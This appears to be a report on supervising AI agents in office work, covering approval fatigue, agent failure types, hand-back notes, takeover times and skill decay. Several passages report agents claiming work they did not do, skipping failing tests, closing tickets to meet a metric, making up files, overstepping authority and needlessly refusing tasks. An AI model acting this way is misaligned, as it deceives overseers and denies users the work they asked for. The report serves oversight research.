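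The last step is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues give reasons to expect it, such as evidence that people prefer flattering models, but they give no case where approvals by tired people made an agent worse. Some of their other evidence is also indirect, including developers' personal accounts and a study of brain activity during essay writing.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for someone to read, whereas an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that no display will restore someone's attention after hours of approving requests.

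Yan's results count against the strong version of either view. Approval at every step stopped 60 percent of the excessive actions and took only about 22 seconds longer than having a model decide when to ask. But the simulated day had only 18 requests, and the session took about 11 minutes. Nobody knows what share of excessive actions it would stop after a month of 200 requests a day, though the gauge experiments suggest the share would be lower.

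The two sides agree more on what to do than on what is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also want companies to define what an agent may do without asking, and to let people review related actions together. The clerk, for example, could approve one list of 30 entries, each with its supporting document beside it, before they go into the accounts, and approve any payment separately. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the changes were less likely to approve risky actions, perhaps because they had something specific to look at.

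### What goes wrong when people delegate to agents

A supervisor also needs to know what to look for. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They found 6,623 and sorted them into 23 categories in seven groups. The group names below are simplified, and the examples apply them to the invoice job.

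| Group | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting resources or stopping early | 29.0% | The agent searches the same folder for an hour |
| Departing from instructions or the plan | 26.8% | It skips the back-order notices |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports 15 entries but posted 14 |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | It changes a supplier's payment terms |
| Poor social conduct | 6.8% | It agrees with the clerk's wrong guess |
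| Exposing information | 2.5% | It sends one supplier another's prices |
| Meeting the measure but missing the point | 1.9% | It closes a case to shorten the queue |

The shares measure how often people post about each failure, mostly on forums for programmers, not how often it happens. An agent stuck in a loop is more interesting to post about than a slightly wrong total, and failures that nobody noticed can't appear in the posts.

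Mittal and colleagues then showed written examples of failures to 73 experienced users. The failures that users considered most serious, such as bypassing a security control, also tended to be those they expected to be hardest to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. People who had met a failure before rated it easier to notice and less serious than people who only thought it possible. This offers limited reassurance, because people cannot report having met a failure that they missed.

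Memory is also a poor record of failures. When asked to describe a time an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 people gave a specific case that fitted the definition, and the answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Thirteen of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, yet nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A manager who asks the clerk "Any problems with the agent?" will hear about only a few, and should hear about more by going through the categories one by one.

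### Why an agent's report of success is weak evidence

The most common type of misrepresentation in the Reddit posts was an agent reporting work it had not done. One user found that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41 percent of developers said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

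An agent's report of success is less informative the more often the agent also reports success after failing. Suppose 80 percent of its results are good and it reports success for all of those. If it also reports success for three-quarters of the bad ones, a result reported as a success has an 84 percent chance of being good, barely above the original 80 percent. If it does so for only a tenth of the bad ones, the chance is 98 percent. A company can estimate the rate of false reports from cases where it knows the right answer, by counting how many of the agent's failures were reported as successes.

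Some false reports are honest mistakes, where the agent bases its summary on the same misunderstanding as its work. An agent that misread the quantity on a delivery note will repeat the wrong number when it explains what it did. Asking whether it is sure may only get a longer version of the same explanation.

Agents also cheat by satisfying a test without doing the task. One developer in the Reddit posts asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped. Another user measured an agent by how quickly it resolved support tickets, and it began marking them as resolved before customers confirmed that their problems were fixed. Only four of the 17 people who rated this kind of failure for Mittal and colleagues had experienced it. But someone who sees only the passing test or the closed ticket can't tell that it happened.

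An agent may also hide that it could not do the work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that ran into obstacles reported unsupported results, replaced a source they could not reach with a different one, or made up files.

One way to test whether an agent makes up results is to give it a task it cannot complete, such as summarising a file that someone has deliberately deleted. An accounts department could remove a delivery note and ask the agent how many boxes the note lists. The agent should reply that the note is missing. If it gives a number instead, its other reports need closer checking too.

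### Checking the work and the checker

An independent test is the easiest remedy where one exists. It compares the result with something the agent did not produce and cannot change. For posted entries, a program can compare each amount in the accounts with the amount the clerk approved. The program has to read the accounts themselves, because the agent's summary would not reveal that the fifteenth entry is missing. The agent also must not control the test, or it may skip or rewrite it.

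Such tests catch only the problems their designer thought of. A program can confirm that an invoice, an order and a delivery note match, but not that the supplier agreed on the phone to send the missing boxes. A person needs to review some of the investigations properly.

In a sampled deep check, the clerk picks a few cases at random and investigates them from scratch. The clerk should write down an explanation before reading the agent's, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. Suppose the agent investigates 100 mismatches a month and gets 20 wrong. If the clerk redoes five, the chance of finding at least one error is about 67 percent. This would take about five hours and catch only one of the 20 errors on average, so sampling can show the clerk that something is wrong but leaves most of the errors in the accounts. Large payments still need a check every time.

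These five hours also serve as a hand-back, because the clerk does the whole subtask again, which is what restored people's attention in the gauge experiment. A company can get both benefits by scheduling the sample for one morning a week, when the phone is quiet.

Neither method measures how well the clerk checks the rest. To measure this, a colleague can plant errors in the agent's results and count how many the clerk finds. Mitchell and colleagues list planted errors among their remedies, and suggest that people who miss them should take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

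Planted errors also let you estimate how many real errors got through. If the clerk finds six of ten planted errors and 12 real ones, the catch rate is about 60 percent, so there were probably about 20 real errors, and about eight are still in the accounts. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. A plausible but false explanation takes more thought to plant than a wrong digit.

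Ten planted errors are too few to judge anyone firmly. A clerk who normally catches 90 percent of errors will miss two or more of the ten about a quarter of the time. Several months of results would allow a fairer judgment.

Planting errors may also keep the clerk alert, because checks will then turn something up. The gauge experiments did not test planted errors, but they support this indirectly, since people noticed far more failures when the software's reliability kept changing. However, somebody has to remove the planted errors that the clerk misses before they cause a wrong payment. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a company could use the scores to judge staff. A clerk whose pay depends on finding planted errors will learn what they look like, and may get worse at finding real ones.

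## Taking a subtask back

If a clerk finds that the agent has been explaining mismatches wrongly, the clerk has to take the investigations back. The agent may also return an investigation because a document is missing or a trigger has fired. Either way, the clerk has to find out how far the agent got before continuing the work.

### The steps of a hand-back

| Step | Driver in an automated car | Clerk taking back an investigation |
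|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hears a warning tone | Sees a message from the agent |
| Shift of attention | Looks up from a phone | Ends a call with a supplier |
| Rebuilding situation awareness | Checks the road and the mirrors | Reads what the agent found and tried |
| Deciding | Chooses between braking and changing lane | Chooses whom to ask next |
| Acting | Brakes or steers | Phones the warehouse |
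| Settling in | Steers less smoothly than usual | Overlooks details of the case |

People under pressure may act before they understand the situation. Even without pressure, they usually perform worse than normal at first because they are still learning what has happened.

A hand-back can succeed only if the person has enough time to take over and then finish any action they start, such as changing lanes.

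### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeover most closely in cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from the warning or hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

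| What lengthened takeover | Average increase |
|---|---|
| Visual warning only, compared with sound or vibration* | 1.41 s |
| More time available | 1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s |
| Having had the eyes closed* | 1.19 s |
| First takeover, compared with the second | 1.00 s |
| No warning, only the hazard itself | 0.58 s |
| No way to anticipate the warning* | 0.54 s |
| Other traffic* | 0.49 s |

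*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers took longer to take back control of the car when they had more time to do it. In one study they braked for a red stop sign after 0.87 seconds, while in another, with a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how urgent the situation seems, and a short time isn't necessarily good. Several studies found that drivers with little time reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

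The average time may also be too low, because it leaves out drivers who never reacted. Nearly all the studies used simulators. Average times and the variation between drivers rose together, so conditions that slow the typical driver probably slow the slowest drivers even more.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied routine takeovers with no time pressure. Their 26 drivers either read a newspaper or watched the automation until the car signalled them to take over. They took longer than drivers in earlier research, and those who had been reading were slower and varied more. Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. This range shows how long some people take when nobody hurries them, but not how long they need in an emergency, because the slowest driver may have been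 able to respond sooner. Stanton told The Engineer's *uk team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* that designers should accommodate the full range instead of the average.

### How much time to allow

Newer research looks at how much time the car should give. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and proposed a simple sum:

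time budget = takeover time + buffer

Drivers need the buffer because takeover time, as defined here, ends at their first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees. After that, they still have to steady the car and avoid the hazard. Across ten studies, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds, and the time budgets researchers recommended left an average buffer of 6 seconds.

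The 6 seconds is only a rough guide. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended time budget was the longest or the only one researchers had tested, so a longer one might have worked better.

Liang and colleagues think that too much time can also do harm, because drivers may treat an early warning as a false alarm. They propose that cars predict how long each driver will need and adjust the time budget. The case against long budgets is weaker than the case against short ones. Older drivers in one reviewed study preferred 45 seconds to 15, and Liang and colleagues present their curve for the decline at long budgets as a hypothesis for others to test.

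### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's civil aviation safety investigators, the BEA, published the official account in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting outside the cockpit.

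| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The co-pilot who is flying takes the controls and soon pulls the nose up |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 46 s | A stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 1 min 30 s | The captain returns |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The pilots needed to lower the nose, but they never recognised the stall.

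The hand-back contributed in three ways. It came without warning, while the aircraft was near the upper limit of its flight envelope (the range of conditions in which it can fly safely). The alarm indicated that the autopilot had disconnected but not why, and no message on the pilots' screens identified the inconsistent speeds. The pilots also had less than a minute before the aircraft left its flight envelope. BEA attributes the flying pilot's abrupt first movements to surprise and a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude.

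The captain then faced a hand-back too. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control and had "tried everything", which gave him almost no useful information. He had missed the first minute and a half, and there was no time to ask about it.

Other causes had little to do with how the autopilot handed control back. The co-pilots did not use the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and neither had practised it at high altitude. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to make things worse. A display that tells pilots how to steer may also have encouraged them to keep the nose up.

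Earlier crews had lost their airspeed readings and autopilot in the same way without straying far from their flight path, so an abrupt hand-back was not enough on its own to cause the crash. But it left the pilots less than a minute to deal with problems they might have solved with more time.

About ten minutes earlier, the same crew had completed a planned handover. Before the captain left, one co-pilot briefed the other on turbulence, clouds, temperature and radio contacts. BEA criticised the captain for leaving no instructions about the weather ahead, but found that the briefing had passed on the necessary information.

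### Stopping safely first

An office agent, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually stop while someone works out what is wrong. Before handing a subtask back, it should reach a safe state, in which nothing gets worse while the work waits. If it stops after posting 14 of 30 entries, it leaves the accounts half updated, and the clerk may post some entries twice. It should either finish the batch or reverse it. It should also leave letters as drafts and hold any payment that would otherwise go out automatically.

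If the agent can't remove a deadline, it has to hand the subtask back early enough for a person to finish it in time. Suppose a disputed payment will go out at 3 pm and the agent can't hold it. The clerk usually sees a message within ten minutes, but one time in ten it takes 45 minutes. The clerk then needs 15 minutes to understand the case and 30 to settle it.

| | Usual case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
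| Noticing the message | 10 min | 45 min |
| Understanding the case | 15 min | 15 min |
| Settling it | 30 min | 30 min |
| Total | 55 min | 90 min |

Handing back at 2 pm fails one time in ten because, as in the driving studies, a plan based on the average person leaves too little time for the people who need the most. The agent should hand back by 1.30 pm, or the company should give it permission to hold payments.

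Office work rarely has a deadline of seconds, but a clerk who takes back a subtask has much more to reconstruct. A driver who looks up can see most of what matters on the road, while the clerk has to find the facts of an invoice dispute in emails, files and the agent's log. Reading a 6,000-word log takes 24 minutes at 250 words a minute.

The reason for the hand-back matters too. A review of adaptive automation in aviation by Vogl and colleagues recommends clear signals of when and why control is changing hands, with ample warning. In an office, the clerk should check the reason before starting on the work, because an agent may hand work back needlessly. One user quoted by Mittal and colleagues had an agent report that it couldn't send email, although it was connected to the user's Gmail account. If an agent returns a case because it has no access to the warehouse log, the clerk can test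 that in a minute and perhaps give the case straight back.

### Choosing the moment

Research on interruptions suggests that hand-backs are better timed between subtasks than in the middle of one. In an experiment Brian Bailey and Joseph Konstan published in 2006, people took 3 to 27 percent longer on their main tasks and made twice as many errors when a side task interrupted them partway through than when it came between tasks. Someone halfway through a comparison has to remember which lines they have checked and which figure looked odd. Once they finish, they have less to remember because the result is on the page.

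A hand-back should preferably come at a natural break in both the clerk's work and the agent's. The agent should interrupt the clerk between tasks, such as phone calls or letters. If it hands back an invoice after matching all 60 lines, the clerk receives a complete list of mismatches, but if it stops at line 37, the clerk has to find out which lines it has compared and whether it finished the last one. An agent that is about to pay the wrong supplier should still stop immediately.

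A short warning can also help. Gregory Trafton and colleagues found in 2003 that people resumed an interrupted task faster if they had a few seconds to prepare before leaving it. These experiments tested people returning to their own work. A clerk who takes over from an agent has a harder job, because they never did the earlier steps and have no memory of them to recover.

### Structured handovers in hospitals

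Hospital doctors face the same difficulty at every change of shift, when they take over patients whom someone else has been treating. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested a structured handover called I-PASS in nine hospitals. The name stands for the five parts of the handover:

- Illness severity: how sick the patient is.
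- Patient summary: what has happened so far.
- Action list: what the next doctor has to do.
- Situation awareness and contingency plans: what might happen, and what to do if it does.
- Synthesis by the receiver: the incoming doctor restates the information.

The study covered 10,740 patients. According to HealthDay's *Better Physician Communication at Shift Change Reduces Errors* (2014), the rate of medical errors fell by 23 percent and the rate of preventable harm to patients by 30 percent. Spoken handovers took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

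A written form alone might achieve less, because I-PASS covered both written and spoken handovers. According to Physician's Weekly, the programme also included role play, observation of real handovers and a publicity campaign. Starmer and colleagues compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements over that period could explain some of the difference. In a later study with a wider range of staff and patients, harm fell by almost half, according to Boston Children's Hospital's *I-PASS this patient to you*. Starmer works at that hospital, so its account is not independent.

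The trial is still good evidence that people lose important information in unstructured handovers, and that a fixed list of what to include, together with training, can prevent some of the resulting harm. It doesn't show how much a note from an AI agent would help.

### What a hand-back note should contain

The clerk needs to know what the agent was trying to do, what it has changed and what remains. The top two items in the table are there for the same reason I-PASS begins with how sick the patient is. The example is the case of the 20 missing boxes.

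| Item | Example | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Decision needed | Should we pay for 100 boxes or 120? | The clerk reads everything without knowing what to look for |
| Deadline | Payment leaves at 3 pm on Thursday | The clerk leaves the case until Friday |
| Goal | Find out what happened to the 20 missing boxes | The clerk solves a different problem |
| Work done | Compared the order, invoice and delivery note; read the back-order notices for March | The clerk repeats the work |
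| Current state | Invoice unpaid; letter to the supplier drafted but not sent | The clerk assumes the supplier has heard from the company |
| Assumptions | There was only one delivery | A wrong guess turns into a fact |
| Failed attempts | Could not open the warehouse log for 14 March | The clerk assumes the log contains nothing useful |
| Actions that can't be undone | Emailed the warehouse at 10.40 to ask for a recount | The clerk asks again, or contradicts the first message |

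A list of what the agent tried, and how each attempt failed, shows the clerk where to look next. Failed attempts are easy to leave out because they seem to have produced nothing. But a summary like "investigated thoroughly" would be as little use to the clerk as "tried everything" was to the captain of Air France 447.

Each statement of fact should link to its evidence. Mittal and colleagues analysed failures described in Reddit posts. In 10.3 percent of them, the agent reported actions it had never taken, and in another 3.2 percent it misdescribed the files or systems it was working with. The software around the agent should therefore use its own records to fill in the work done, the current state and the irreversible actions. The agent has to supply its assumptions, because no log will reliably contain them. It should add each assumption when it makes it, since context compaction could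 remove it before a long session ends.

The clerk should also summarize the handoff, much as the receiver does in the last step of I-PASS. Because an agent may agree with a mistaken summary, the clerk can write one sentence on what seems to have happened to the boxes and check it against the delivery note rather than with the agent.

### Continuing or starting again

The clerk can start over instead of continuing from where the agent stopped. Suppose the whole investigation takes an hour by hand, and the agent has left 20 minutes of work. To continue, the clerk also needs ten minutes to check the agent's evidence, plus five to read a good note or 24 to read the full log. There is also a 20 percent chance that a mistake in the agent's work forces the clerk to start again at the end, which adds an average of 12 minutes.

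| | With a note | With only the log |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 5 min | 24 min |
| Checking evidence | 10 min | 10 min |
| Remaining work | 20 min | 20 min |
| Average cost of starting again | 12 min | 12 min |
| Total | 47 min | 66 min |

The clerk saves 13 minutes by continuing from the note rather than starting from scratch, but would do better to ignore the agent's work if there were no note. A good note therefore also makes handing the work to the agent more worthwhile in the first place.

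These figures are invented, and it is hard to find experiments from 2025 and 2026 that measure how well people take over an agent's unfinished work. Studies of agents, such as OpenAI's, more often count how frequently people step in. Those counts don't show how long people took to understand what the agent had done or how many mistakes they made afterwards.

A company can test whether the note helps, using the next 40 investigations that the agent hands back. The clerk gets the note and the log in half the cases, chosen at random, and only the log in the rest. The company records how long the clerk takes to finish, and a colleague who doesn't know which cases had a note checks the results for errors. If times typically vary by about 20 minutes around the average, a test of this size would reliably detect a difference of 19 minutes, as in the example, but not one below about 18.

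## Skill decay and practice

A clerk who takes back an investigation after leaving this work to an agent for a year needs to remember how to investigate, as well as a good hand-back note. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation removes the practice people need when it fails. She was writing about industrial plants, where operators watch automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator corrects the process with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct again. An operator who has only watched for a long time may become inexperienced again. Taking over also calls for more skill than usual, because something is usually wrong with the process by then.

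The same applies to knowledge. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching can't replace that experience. Some people at the time worried that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation would lack this experience. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to step in. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), an economic model of firms that use AI, similarly finds that as the AI fails less often, workers have to do more of the task themselves to keep their skill.

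### Three kinds of loss

Delegating work to an agent can weaken a workforce in three ways:

- An expert's skill fades. A clerk who used to investigate mismatches well forgets which records to look at. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls this deskilling and considers it the easiest harm to spot, because the person starts failing assessments they used to pass.
- A novice never acquires the skill. A clerk who joins after the agent has taken over the investigations may never do one from start to finish.
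- A worker keeps the skill but checks less carefully. This is complacency, and it can set in within an hour, long before any skill has faded.

A company can test whether a clerk has lost skill or become complacent by giving the clerk some old mismatches without the agent's explanations. If the clerk solves them but misses errors in the agent's work, more practice at investigating won't help much. Planting errors in the agent's work or changing how the clerk checks it would work better.

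### How fast unused skills fade

The standard estimate of skill decay comes from a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports their results and repeats the analysis for skills that involve physical movement. The table gives the average loss in standard deviations. A loss of one standard deviation moves an average performer to about the 16th percentile of the original group.

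| Time without use | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, accuracy of physical skills |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| 8–14 days | 1.52 | 0.75 |
| 15–28 days | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 29–90 days | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 91–180 days | 1.39 | 0.18 |
| 181–365 days | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| Over a year | 1.27 | 2.51 |

Arthur's figures don't rise steadily, probably because different studies used different tasks. Arthur's figure for more than a year is based on only three results, and Tatel's 0.18 on two. Both analyses still show a large loss after six months. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that Arthur and colleagues found that people lost cognitive skills and accuracy faster than physical skills.

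Tatel then added newer studies, for a total of 457 sources. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which appears to be the journal version, estimates that people who don't use a skill lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

These are the best available averages, but they are an uncertain guide to office work. Every task in the newer analysis involved movement, so it doesn't cover reading invoices or working out what happened to a delivery. If cognitive skills fade faster, the clerk may have less than 6.5 months. On the other hand, people kept real-world skills better than artificial ones taught in laboratories. There is also little data on long gaps, since only 14 of the 493 intervals that Tatel found were longer than a year.

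### What airline pilots keep and lose

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Their hand-flying held up well. Even with the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to steer both turned off, they strayed off course on only one of 48 assignments during the arrival.

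The pilots did worse when they had to navigate with radio beacons and paper charts instead of the flight computer. None of them had practised this recently.

| Step | Pilots who made a serious error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tuning the radio to a beacon | 1 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
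| Flying the right heading afterwards | 6 |

The pilots remembered how to operate the equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to keep track of where they were and decide what to do next, tasks the flight computer normally does for them.

Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly turning off the system that warns of failures. All 16 pilots noticed a problem with the altimeter, but the five who did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit all left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, as on Air France 447, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning.

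Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that people may keep their cognitive skills by following closely what the automation does. But weaker pilots may be more prone to distraction, and nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the errors don't prove a decline. A 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which Casner and colleagues describe, tested people before and after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills stayed mostly intact, but their cognitive skills deteriorated significantly.

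Hand-flying skills can decay too. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as being more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, whereas *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a precise manual approach. Gan and Gan report that recent practice predicted the pilots' performance better than total flight experience did.

For the clerk, typing entries into the accounts is probably like hand-flying. Deciding which record to check next, or noticing that two documents can't both be right, is closer to the skills the pilots had lost.

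### Doctors looking for polyps

The most discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen (summarised in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

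Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. After it arrived, doctors working without it found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The doctors may have become less skilled, but the study can't rule out other causes. The patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed, and Zhou notes that it isn't clear whether chance alone decided who was examined without AI in the later period. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking during each examination, which affects how much they find. Venet Osmani, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been rushed or tired.

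The result is more convincing because the later group included more men, who were more likely to have an adenoma, so detection should have risen. But Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025) gives a detection rate of 25.3 percent for examinations with AI in the same period, which weakens the case. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, doctors with AI should have done at least as well as the 28.4 percent recorded before it arrived. The difference could be chance, but it may be a sign that something else about the patients or the work had changed.

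Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill, especially as they were still doing some examinations without AI. A change in habits, such as looking around the screen less, seems at least as likely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study that directly measured clinicians' unaided skill after they had used AI. A prospective study is a better way to settle the matter than a comparison of old records. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* has this design and uses a Norwegian quality measure based on polyps of at least 5 mm.

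### Learning a skill with AI

In one randomised trial with novices, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers completed two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percent of the total, although the paper gives 17 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs to supervise an AI. The group without AI ran into more errors and probably learned from having to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

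Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| A few questions at first, then it wrote the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| It repeatedly checked or fixed their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Questions about concepts only | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Requests for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
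| It wrote the code, then they asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The table doesn't show that asking for explanations improves learning, because the groups are tiny and people chose their own approaches. More curious or able programmers may ask more questions. The comparison between the two halves of the experiment is much stronger evidence, but it covers only about an hour and a quiz taken immediately afterwards. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because users don't have to work out what to ask.

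*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People solved puzzles alone, then with help on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse when they went back to working alone. Again, people chose whether to ask.

The evidence over longer periods is only observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose activity showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those who had reached elite contests. One explanation is that contests without AI select for people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the largest datasets on AI use don't measure learning, and the experiments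 that do have at most about a thousand participants.

The evidence that novices lose out is therefore stronger than the evidence that experts' skills fade, at least over an hour. Novices' loss may also be harder to notice, because a new clerk has no earlier performance to compare with. Companies that hire fewer juniors, as Anthropic has done for technical work, avoid this problem today but will have fewer experienced people later.

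### Which skills no longer need keeping

Some skills can decay without much harm. Accountants once added up long columns by hand, and few companies would now pay them to stay good at it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people working with AI are often more capable than before. According to the paper, the field evidence that they become less capable when working without it consists of one contested observational study, an analogy with aviation, and some small or correlational findings. The paper contrasts this with a large body of evidence from earlier technologies that points the other way.

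That is a fair objection to general alarm about deskilling, but a company can't tell from an average across technologies whether its clerk could still trace the 20 missing boxes if the agent stopped working tomorrow.

A company can also sensibly let a skill decay and still be badly exposed when its software fails. Gan and Gan show this with a mathematical model in which an organisation pays for staff to practise checking work that software also checks. With the best software in their example, staff and software together catch 99.3 percent of errors, compared with 86.8 percent with the worst. But because the best software makes human skill less valuable from day to day, the organisation using it stops paying for routine practice. When the software first fails, its staff catch 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75 percent at the organisation with the worst software. These figures follow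 from the model's assumptions and aren't measurements. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it, so complacency isn't the cause.

As a rule of thumb, a skill is worth keeping if someone must use it to instruct the agent, check its work or take over from it.

| Skill | Instruct? | Check? | Take over? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up columns by hand | No | No, a program can | No, a spreadsheet can | Let it go |
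| Typing entries into the accounts | No | No | Yes, if the agent fails at month end | Keep, with little practice |
| Finding out why quantities differ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Knowing how each supplier behaves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Writing routine letters from scratch | No | Only to spot a wrong fact or tone | No, a template will do | Let most of it go |

A department may need only two people who can investigate mismatches. One is not enough, because that person will sometimes be on holiday. Whether anyone must be able to take over from the agent depends on how long the work can wait. If the agent is unavailable for a day and no payment is due, the company can leave the invoices until the agent is back.

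Promising to retrain people when needed isn't enough if training is slow. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, staff lose 10 percent of their capability in each period and new training takes four periods to take effect. The organisation has to start with about 1.37 times the capability it needs, or it will fall short before the training helps.

A skill that fails the test may still support one that passes. For instance, a company that hands line matching to an AI agent has to find another way to teach new clerks what ordinary invoices look like, such as having them match a month of old invoices.

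### Manual work on a schedule

The most direct remedy for skill decay is to keep doing some of the work. US regulators set minimums for this in several jobs (Gan and Gan; Casner and colleagues).

| Job | Recent practice required |
|---|---|
| Airline pilot | Three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days |
| Pilot flying on instruments | No more than six months without flying |
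| Pilot flying by sight, without passengers | Almost two years without flying is allowed |
| Nuclear reactor operator | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter |

A reactor operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. Operators also take a test every year and practise certain emergencies. Flying on instruments requires more mental work than flying by sight, so its shorter limit fits the finding that cognitive skills need more frequent practice.

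None of these minimums ensures that pilots fly without automation. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded to an increase in manual handling errors by encouraging airlines to include manual flying in normal operations and training. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying and would have difficulty finding out how often they did it. Surveys and simulator tests link recent practice to better flying, but no trial seems to have compared airlines with and without a policy of encouraging manual flying.

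Bainbridge suggested that operators in industrial plants control the process by hand for a short period each shift. At one automated plant she knew of, operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were there to stop them, so some evidently wanted the practice. Nuclear designers have become interested in changing how work is divided between operators and automation during operation. O'Hara and Higgins, who visited a designer developing such a system, list the loss of manual skills among the problems it might reduce. The benefits they found were in performance and understanding at the time, not in operators' skills months later. Short returns to manual work also make people better at noticing failures, a separate benefit that appears within minutes.

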